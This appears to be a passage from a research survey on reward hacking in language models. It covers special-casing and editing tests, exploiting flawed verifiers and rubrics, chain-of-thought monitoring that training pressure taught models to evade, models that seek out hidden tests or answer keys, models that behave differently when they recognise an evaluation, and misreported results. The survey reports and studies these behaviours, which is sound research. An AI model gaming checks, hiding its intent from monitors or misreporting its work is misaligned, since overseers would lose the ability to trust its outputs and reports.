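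This argument works best against the claim that a model pursues acceptance as a goal. Turner's "reward optimizer" is a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. A model can represent its grader without having any such preference, just as an engineer who knows what a safety inspector checks may still care mainly about the bridge. But the argument also bears on representation. If training strengthens the computations already at work, it would not particularly favor a feature for "will be accepted" in a model that passes its tests by solving problems.

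Two of the essay's qualifications are important for language models. First, Turner had not analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Unlike the robot, which starts out knowing nothing about buttons, a language model has read about unit tests, answer keys, exam technique and reward hacking before its first graded attempt. It can therefore think about the grader early in training, and if those thoughts help, training can strengthen them. Second, Turner conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking would be useful in every task, while each task-specific skill would be useful in only one.

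### Why varied training might favor modeling the grader

Later writers have developed that concession into the main reply to Turner. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model with no ready habit for a training task still gets reward at once if it can work out what will score well and acts on that. Each new task of this kind strengthens the same general tendency, whereas a habit that suits a single task is strengthened only by that task. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each passage.

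Faulty graders add to the advantage of aiming at acceptance, just as mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator. Mallen and Shlegeris note that if some of the tests are wrong, aiming at correctness earns strictly less reward.

*Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, puts the reply into a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about how to get reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

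*R* = *z* · *a* + (1 − *z*) · *b*

where *z* is the share of attempts that reason about reward, *a* is the average reward of those attempts, and *b* is the average reward of the others. Suppose *z* starts at 1 percent, *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.4. Reasoning about reward does better, so training raises *z*. But training also improves *b*, and 99 percent of the practice goes into the ordinary approach. On a single task, *b* may catch up with *a* while *z* is still small, and then nothing pushes *z* any higher.

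Training on many tasks can change the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and ordinary skills don't, because each task then raises *z* for all the others, while each *b* has to improve by itself. In simulations, reasoning about reward came to dominate once there were enough different tasks. The less likely the model was to reason this way at the start, the more tasks it took, and the relation was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

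The result depends on assumptions, some of which the post calls unrealistic. Reasoning about reward must give an advantage at the outset and carry over between tasks at least as well as the skills it competes with. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the attempts that reason about reward. One reader objected that arithmetic probably carries over very well too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same goes for debugging, checking one's work and reading a problem carefully. Varied training favors any skill that is useful across tasks, including these.

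So the argument from varied environments depends on whether knowledge of graders carries over better than knowledge of how to solve problems. That probably depends more on the graders than on the tasks. A developer might use thousands of different problems but only a few kinds of reward, such as test suites and one learned verifier. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that one narrow motive for each kind would then be enough, without a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Narrow motives are also quicker to compute than reasoning about the grader afresh each time. The general habit is most useful when the graders vary and the model can infer from the prompt or surrounding files which one it faces.

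OpenAI researchers found that, in a large training run across varied environments, the o3 model reasoned more about how it was graded as training went on. This is some evidence for the reply, but there was no comparison run with less varied training, so variety may not have been the cause. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, which would train small language models on one task at a time and then on progressively larger sets of tasks. If the reply is right, a model trained on more tasks should need less of a head start before reasoning about reward takes over.

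## Coding models that special-case their tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and its tests check three words: "banana", "sky" and "queue". This function passes all three:

```
def count_vowels(word):
    if word == "banana":
        return 3
    if word == "sky":
        return 0
    if word == "queue":
        return 4
```

It returns nothing for any other word. This is *special-casing*, which means writing code that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs without solving the general problem.

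Unlike the function that lost its sorting order, which a false belief about Python could explain, this one can't be explained by any false belief about vowels. Special-casing therefore looks like good evidence that a model tracks its grader, though how good depends on what the model had access to.

A model that can read the three tests only has to copy their answers into its code, which requires no idea of how anyone scores the program. A fixed habit, such as skipping any test that keeps failing, can work without any reasoning. But if the tests are hidden, a model that tries to pass them without solving the task has to predict what they check, which requires a model of the grader. Most of the published evidence concerns tests that the model could read.

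### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the system card (safety document) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, Anthropic reported that the model occasionally special-cased tests when it worked as an agent, running code and editing files by itself. It usually did this by returning the expected values directly, but sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output.

The model usually tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging. It sometimes added special cases, but only after repeated failures, typically when it couldn't find a complete solution or when the tests conflicted with each other. It often labeled the code in a comment as a special case for a particular test.

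Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. The company made partial fixes before release and advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions. It published no rates, so it is hard to know how often the behavior occurred.

This account supports little more than the claim that the model's behavior fits the grader. The comments show that the model had identified its code as a special case, so it was not confused about what it was writing. But they don't mention reward, and a model trying to fool human readers would be unlikely to label the special case. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to write a special case when general solutions keep failing. Training would reinforce that sequence whenever it ended in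 a pass. The model also tried general solutions first, which suggests that reward hacking had not replaced its attempts to solve the problem.

### What OpenAI's model wrote about its tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the training of OpenAI's most capable reasoning model at the time. The model had to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. It found two shortcuts that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped. Both spread to nearly every training environment, then dropped sharply when the team fixed the bugs that allowed them.

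Other shortcuts worked only on particular problems. When test coverage was poor, the model wrote placeholders instead of working functions. In one task it found a copy of the reference solution that someone had failed to remove.

The model often wrote openly about this in its chains of thought. In one, it noted that the tests checked only a certain function, judged that a real solution would be hard, and considered how to "fudge" the result. When it ended a program early, it wrote, "This is unnatural but tests might pass". In another task, it tried for a while to write a correct program and failed, then wrote "Let's hack" as it decided to return the error codes that the tests expected.

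These passages are better evidence of grader-modeling than a special-cased program is, because the model wrote down what it predicted the tests would accept and then wrote code to match. This shows that the model represented what the tests would accept, at least in its text, and the prediction probably influenced its answer. In the remark about the unnatural solution, the model also judged the program separately from the tests. In cases like this, the model kept its knowledge of the world while also modeling the grader.

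It is less clear how many of the hacks came about in this way. Baker and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for the two widespread shortcuts. It caught 60 percent of the hacks when it saw only the model's actions and 95 percent when it also saw the chain of thought, so the reasoning usually revealed the hack. But if a trick works on almost every task, the model may first arrive at it by reasoning and later use it out of habit, even if its chain of thought still mentions the trick.

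A model's written reasoning can also leave out important information. In a separate test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic supplied clues to the answers of multiple-choice questions and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the model's reasoning acknowledged them. The average score was 0.30 on one set of questions and 0.19 on another. For the clues that Anthropic classed as reward hacking, the average was zero on both sets.

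### What happened when training penalized the reasoning

Baker and colleagues next trained a less capable model in the same kind of environment. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed with the model's edits but failed at least one test after they undid those edits.

In an ordinary run, cheating rose steadily, and by halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of it. In a second run, an attempt earned reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. Early in training, the second run produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary run and no more cheating. Later, the model still cheated at a fairly high rate, though less than in the ordinary run, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example,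 the model reasoned about a few possible fixes and which files to look at, then changed a test so that it would pass trivially.

The monitor had become part of the grader, and the model's behavior came to fit this larger grader. Baker and colleagues describe the model as hiding its intent. It may still have represented "this will pass" in its activations and only stopped writing it down. But training may instead have turned test-editing into a reflex, leaving no intent to hide. The researchers note that these hacks were simple and that more complex ones may need explicit reasoning. The text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and this experiment did not examine the model's activations.

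Models can also leave hacks out of their reasoning even when training doesn't penalize mentioning them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open models on documents about testing software, then with GRPO on programming problems. The grader had three known weaknesses. All four models learned to exploit it, but they differed in which weakness they mainly used. The two models based on Qwen concealed or disguised the hack in about 30 percent of cases. The other two, based on Llama and Gemma, did so in nearly all cases, mostly by not mentioning it.

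When a model mostly uses one trick and doesn't comment on it, the trick looks a lot like a fixed habit. The researchers also checked the programs with a stricter grader that blocked all three tricks but ran the same test inputs. Some of the Qwen models' programs still passed, mainly because they contained hard-coded test answers.

In a related experiment, the system prompt described the tricks to the models. After training, one Qwen model could still identify them as reward hacks when the researchers questioned it, but it wrongly described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

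Models can also pick up hacks from other models' code. Hu and colleagues showed various models programs that one of the trained Qwen models had written, as references for new tasks. After seeing ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85 percent of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. The researchers suggest that this hack spread easily because it looked like reusable test infrastructure. A model could copy it for that reason without any belief about what earns reward.

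Knowing about reward hacking seems, by itself, to have little effect on whether a model hacks its tests. For the preliminary 2025 study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking. In tasks that tempted the model to hack, the share of responses that reasoned about maximizing reward rose from 0.1 to 4.5 percent. But in a coding task whose grading code had an obvious flaw, attempts to overwrite the tests rose only from 0.02 to 0.09 percent, and realistic further training removed the increase.

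### Tests that no correct program can pass

Special-casing is hard to count on ordinary benchmarks because a program that passes may be a genuine solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task. It creates two versions of each of 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench and 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench.

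In one version, a single expected output is wrong. For example, the task description implies that a function should return 2 for an input, but the test requires 3. In the other version, a new test contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to return two different results. The standard instructions told models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and never to edit the tests, so any pass is a hack.

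The models could read and edit the tests and submit several times. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests included one wrong expected output, but only 2.9 percent of the corresponding LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. Newer models have since superseded all three.

The instructions made a large difference in some settings and a small one in others. The following results are all for contradictory tests:

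| Change to the setup | Tasks | Model | Share of tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% → 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
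| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% → 12% |

ImpossibleBench measures what models do when the tests used for grading contradict the task description. But the user supplies the tests too, so a model that finds one unexpected value in them may treat it as a correction to the description, as a human programmer might. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test by citing backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

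Contradictory tests leave less room for innocent explanations, since no sensible function returns two different outputs for the same input. To pass without editing the tests, a model has to either exploit how they compare values or keep track of earlier calls. GPT-5 and o3 each used a mixture of such methods. This is fairly good behavioral evidence that a representation of how the tests work shaped their code, although they could read the tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which takes much less understanding.

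The results are weaker evidence that the models pursued acceptance as a goal. If GPT-5's overriding goal had been to pass, changing the wording or giving it a chance to stop should not have made so much difference. Much of its hacking probably came from how it interpreted the request, or from having no other obvious way to finish. But a model whose goal was a high score could also have taken the strict instructions as a sign that stopping would now score higher. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes what the model believes about the grader while keeping the user's wishes the same.

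Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The model hacked in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt, 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70 percent when METR simply asked it not to reward hack.

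### Rates in 2026

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model had a lower reward hacking rate on impossible coding problems than any earlier model Anthropic had tested. Rogero collects results from METR and from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The newest results come from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which used an unfinished benchmark of tasks designed to elicit cheating.

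| Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of METR's MirrorCode tasks | Tried to hack in about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Hacked 37.5%, or 20% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Cheated in about 30% | peralice |
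| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Cheated in about 10% | peralice |

These rates don't establish a trend, because each test counts something different. Looking up a published fix, for instance, is not special-casing. The rate may also be too low when a test relies on another model to spot cheating. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass is known to be a hack, Claude models acting as monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of the hacks on SWE-bench tasks.

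Cheating has not declined steadily across OpenAI's models. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model on METR's main set of software tasks. The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while the SpecBench benchmark showed less hacking among more capable models. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

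A low hacking rate may mean that a model has stopped hacking, or that it behaves better when it recognizes a test. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

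That line would not have changed a fixed habit, so Fable 5.2's cheating in this task probably depended on what it believed about its situation. This is some evidence that a representation of the evaluator influences its behavior. However, the model may have taken the line as a hint that the shortcut was unwelcome. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also kept exploiting weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task. In some of the tempting tasks, it misreported the numbers its code used, which at first made the cheating look like a grader's false alarm.

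### Tests the model cannot see

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, hacking on ImpossibleBench fell almost to zero. The benchmark is poorly suited to showing whether models anticipate hidden tests, because its altered tests contradict the task description. Even a model that knew very well how programmers write tests could not have predicted them. Most of the few programs that passed seem to have been written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

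Some models have tried to find the hidden tests instead of guessing them. According to Rogero, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite. To do this, the model had to represent that hidden tests existed and that seeing them would help, but it did not have to predict what was in them.

Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to inferring an unseen grader. Rogero recounts Anthropic's finding that, during a web-research test called BrowseComp, the model sometimes identified the benchmark and then searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. The model had not been told which benchmark it was taking, so it must have used what it had learned about such tests.

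It is harder to show that models predict what hidden tests contain. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed tests that raters wrote later, but a general preference for easy inputs would also explain that. The clearest examples come from OpenAI's o3, whose chains of thought contain explicit guesses about what hidden tests will check.

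## Answer checkers and learned verifiers that accept wrong answers

Most of the coding models that special-cased their tests could read those tests. In mathematics, logic and science, a model usually sees only the question, and the checker runs after the model answers. If the model's answers start to exploit a flaw in the checker, the model must have learned the flaw during training or guessed it from the wording of the question.

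### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) looked for models fitting the checker instead of the task in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many differently written rules can be right, so the usual checker only tests whether the answer gives every train the right label, instead of comparing it with a key. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, though it explains nothing and can't classify a new train.

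To catch these lists, the researchers also checked each answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works on the copy because the colors are the same, but a list that mentions "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed one. The full set had 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

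| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
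| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 0 | 1–2% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2–7% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take the shortcut, but their table supports a weaker claim. Every model that took shortcuts had probably gone through RLVR. OLMo 3 had too, yet it took none, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, took 13. The researchers had to presume how the OpenAI models were trained. The Ministral models wrote valid logical syntax only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass with a list.

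A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the usual checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, after which the reward kept rising while the score leveled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the reward and the score stayed together throughout. So the flaw in the usual checker caused the shortcut, at least in this model.

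It is less clear that these models represent the checker. The prompt asks for a rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, which is what the checker tests. A model could produce a list by following that sentence literally and ignoring the request for an underlying pattern. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list as a rule ("a train is eastbound if it has this car, or that car, or ..."). Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the prompt's request for a rule could also explain the format. They acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model represents the shortcut explicitly.

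GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort and 83 at high effort, so it probably turned to listing only after failing to find a rule. At high effort it also solved far more of the hardest puzzles properly, so the shortcut did not replace its ability to find rules.

### Verifiers that accept almost empty answers

Learned verifiers have cruder flaws, which Zhao and colleagues noticed when a training run collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of the model's outputs in that run became "Thought Process:". Zhao's team then gave a range of verifiers ten near-empty answers to questions from five datasets. The answers included a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81 percent of them, Qwen2.5 72B 67 percent, GPT-4o 15 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12 percent and OpenAI's o1 6 percent. The rates varied widely between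 datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost never did so on a set of general questions.

Larger verifiers were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models judged answers well and had few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool. Asking the verifier to reason first and taking a majority vote sometimes made the results worse. Showing the verifier only the response and the reference answer, without the question, helped a great deal in mathematics. It cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate on grade-school problems from 88 percent to zero. Perhaps a verifier that sees the question works out the answer itself and then approves its own work.

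To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled those sentences as wrong answers, and added them to a verifier's training data. The resulting verifiers accepted each of the ten near-empty answers at most 5.4 percent of the time on every dataset, and they agreed with human judges about as well as other good verifiers did.

Rule-based checkers err in the other direction, by rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues found that the share of right answers they recognize falls as the model being graded gets stronger, and drops below 60 percent on general science questions. These checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, so a model can learn little about them except which notation they can parse. If a model learns to write "0.5" because the checker can't parse "1/2", it has learned something about its grader, but its answers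 are no less accurate.

Huang's team had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, to recover the correct ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B with this combination raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. They then trained the small verifier on labeled judgments. On a fixed set of answers, it recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was a worse grader to train against. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers kept falling. The model had learned to produce answers such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

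xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first, held up much better. Throughout a similar run, its average score stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

A verifier's flaw affects a model only if the model finds it. Before its extra training, the small verifier accepted empty symbols in 24 percent of the researchers' attempts to fool it, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't strong enough. Luck also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

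These collapses are the most dramatic cases of reward hacking in mathematics, but they are weak evidence that models learn to model the grader. A model can earn reward on almost any question by answering "{", so it doesn't have to estimate what the verifier will accept for each one.

Developers keep using learned verifiers because many answers are too varied for rules to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong learned verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. But Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that learned verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. One accepted 34 percent of wrong answers on a standard mathematics test where a rule-based checker accepted none. Another, which had no reference answer, rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. A verifier that looks adequate at the start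 of training may therefore become much less adequate as the model improves.

### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. A language model grades the response by marking which criteria it meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the grader marks only the first and last criteria as met, the reward is 0.7.

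In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 iterations, they used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether responses met the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three judged the criterion unmet.

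| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the additional reward the model earned from the weak grader late in training was undeserved. The rise in undeserved reward matters more than its level, since the three judges may be stricter than the grader. For the same reason, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one, treats only a widening gap between them as a sign of hacking. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

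The wrong credits were subtler errors than accepting a colon. If a criterion requires a response to name a drug and warn about its interaction with alcohol, the grader might give credit for the drug alone, infer a warning that the response never states, or accept a general remark about side effects. Each kind of error made up roughly a third of the 53,447 wrong credits. The proportions barely changed during training and were almost the same for both graders, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

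A model of the grader seems more likely to develop here, because what passes depends on the question. But the mixture of errors stayed stable, which is some evidence against it. If the trained model had been learning which kind of error this grader missed most often, its errors should have shifted toward that kind. A general habit of touching on every relevant topic without committing to details would produce all three kinds at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as other habits that can raise rubric scores.

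Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write responses, and checked how likely the model would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. Under the strong grader, the model's ordinary answers kept getting closer to the ones it wrote with the rubric. Under the weak grader, they got closer until the middle of training, then the trend stalled or reversed while the reward kept rising. This hints that the model could still aim at the criteria when it saw them, although training no longer moved its ordinary answers that way.

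A strong grader did not solve every problem, because a rubric can leave things out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The grader applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria rewarded including information more than they penalized getting it wrong.

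### Gains from random rewards

A model's benchmark score can rise during RLVR even if the checker has taught it neither mathematics nor what the checker accepts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards*, a study led from the University of Washington. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy before training was 49.4 percent.

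| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The coin toss rewarded right and wrong answers equally often. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from it, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, Qwen's answers were right 61 percent of the time when they contained code and 28 percent when they didn't. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 to over 90 percent.

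In a later version, Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to GRPO's cap on how far one update can change a word's probability. With a 20 percent cap, for example, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the cap never limits its increase. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the cap restricts upward pushes less for words the model already favors.

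The model may have favored the right answers because it had seen them before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 55 percent of cases and answered 54 percent of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 4 and 2 percent. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems. Wu's team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the same effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

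Memorized test problems explain much of the original result, but probably not all of it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reported gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and argued that the cap doesn't cause them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of answers. The later checkpoint began at 13.5 percent accuracy and reached 80 percent in its best run, while the earlier one never got above 14 percent. The later checkpoint's average gains were much smaller, 4.5 or 13.7 points depending on which checkpoint had written the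 answers. The 80 percent was therefore a lucky run, but the model must already have had the ability for luck to bring it out.

When a coin toss decides the reward, the reward doesn't depend on the answer, so a model has nothing to predict and Qwen's gain can't have come from modeling the checker. This holds despite the discovery of memorized problems, and whether the gain came from recall, formatting or dormant skill. Qwen also improved when particular wrong answers were rewarded. A model that had learned to predict that answer key, and answered accordingly, should have done worse on the test, yet Qwen did much better.

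But these results imply only that a gain need not come from modeling the checker. They don't show where gains come from when the reward is informative, as it was in Helff's controlled experiment, where the model did come to fit the checker's flaw. The results also depend heavily on the model, so a finding about Qwen may not hold for others.

### When a later event sets the reward

Forecasting is close to the opposite extreme. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave models yes-or-no questions about world events, along with news articles from before the date of the prediction. They used 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. The reward, according to *FutureWorld* (2026), was the negative of the Brier score:

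reward = −(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gives, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A model that answers 0.7 loses 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.21. The average loss would be 0.30 for an answer of 1 and 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. An answer of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss, so the model scores best with this grader by reporting the true probability.

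The best system, which combined seven trained models, had an average Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger frontier models of the time. It made a 10 percent return in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket.

When a model is trained to forecast events and rewarded according to what happens, a representation of what will be rewarded is nearly the same as a representation of what will happen, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A single outcome is a noisy guide, since a sensible forecast of 70 percent still scores badly when the event doesn't happen, but the model can't learn to cause that noise.

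Rewards based on forecasting questions can still diverge from what happened in the world. Someone has to decide whether the event took place, and a badly worded question can resolve against common sense. Synthetic questions may have wrong answers. If the event is in the past, a model may remember the outcome instead of predicting it. *FutureWorld* avoids this last problem by training an agent, which searches for its own information, on a continuous stream of questions about future events. It also describes a system by UniPat AI that scores the forecasting process with rubrics, which makes the reward depend on a fallible judge again.

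### Which errors are worth learning

A grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can cause the errors. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent accuracy on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 76 percent under clean rewards. Such errors slow learning but contain no pattern to exploit. Models differ in how many flipped rewards they tolerate, and a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent.

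Errors with a pattern can do far more harm. Egashira and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, built arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 percent, versus 85.6 percent under an accurate checker. When the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64 percent. When the checker accepted a word only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the word helped an answer and how often the model initially used it.

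A model can exploit a pattern this simple with the same habit on every question, so it gains little from representing the grader. Representing the grader helps when the grader's errors are common and depend on the content of the answer. The checker that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 makes errors that depend on content, but representing them helps only a model that often misses by one. Rubric graders meet both conditions better. To exploit one deliberately, a model would have to predict which half of a requirement the grader will miss in a given response, and it could do that best if it also represented what a full answer would contain.

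## An experiment in which the model bluffs but its activations keep the truth

The studies of answer checkers and learned verifiers mostly measured what models answered, so they leave open whether a model that has learned to give rewarded wrong answers still represents the right ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately rewarded small models in training for making a false claim, worked out when the models would learn to make it, and checked whether the activations still separated the true cases from the false ones.

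### A reward that pays for an unchecked claim

Each problem in the main task is written in Datalog, a simple logic language, and involves 20 statements. It gives some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal follows. For example, if A and B are facts, C follows. If the only rule for E needs both C and D, and nothing yields D, E does not follow.

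The model answers DERIVABLE or UNDERIVABLE and supports its verdict with a certificate. For DERIVABLE the certificate is a proof. For UNDERIVABLE it is a refutation, which lists everything that does follow. A program checks the certificate, and the reward depends on the verdict and the result of the check:

| Verdict | Certificate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
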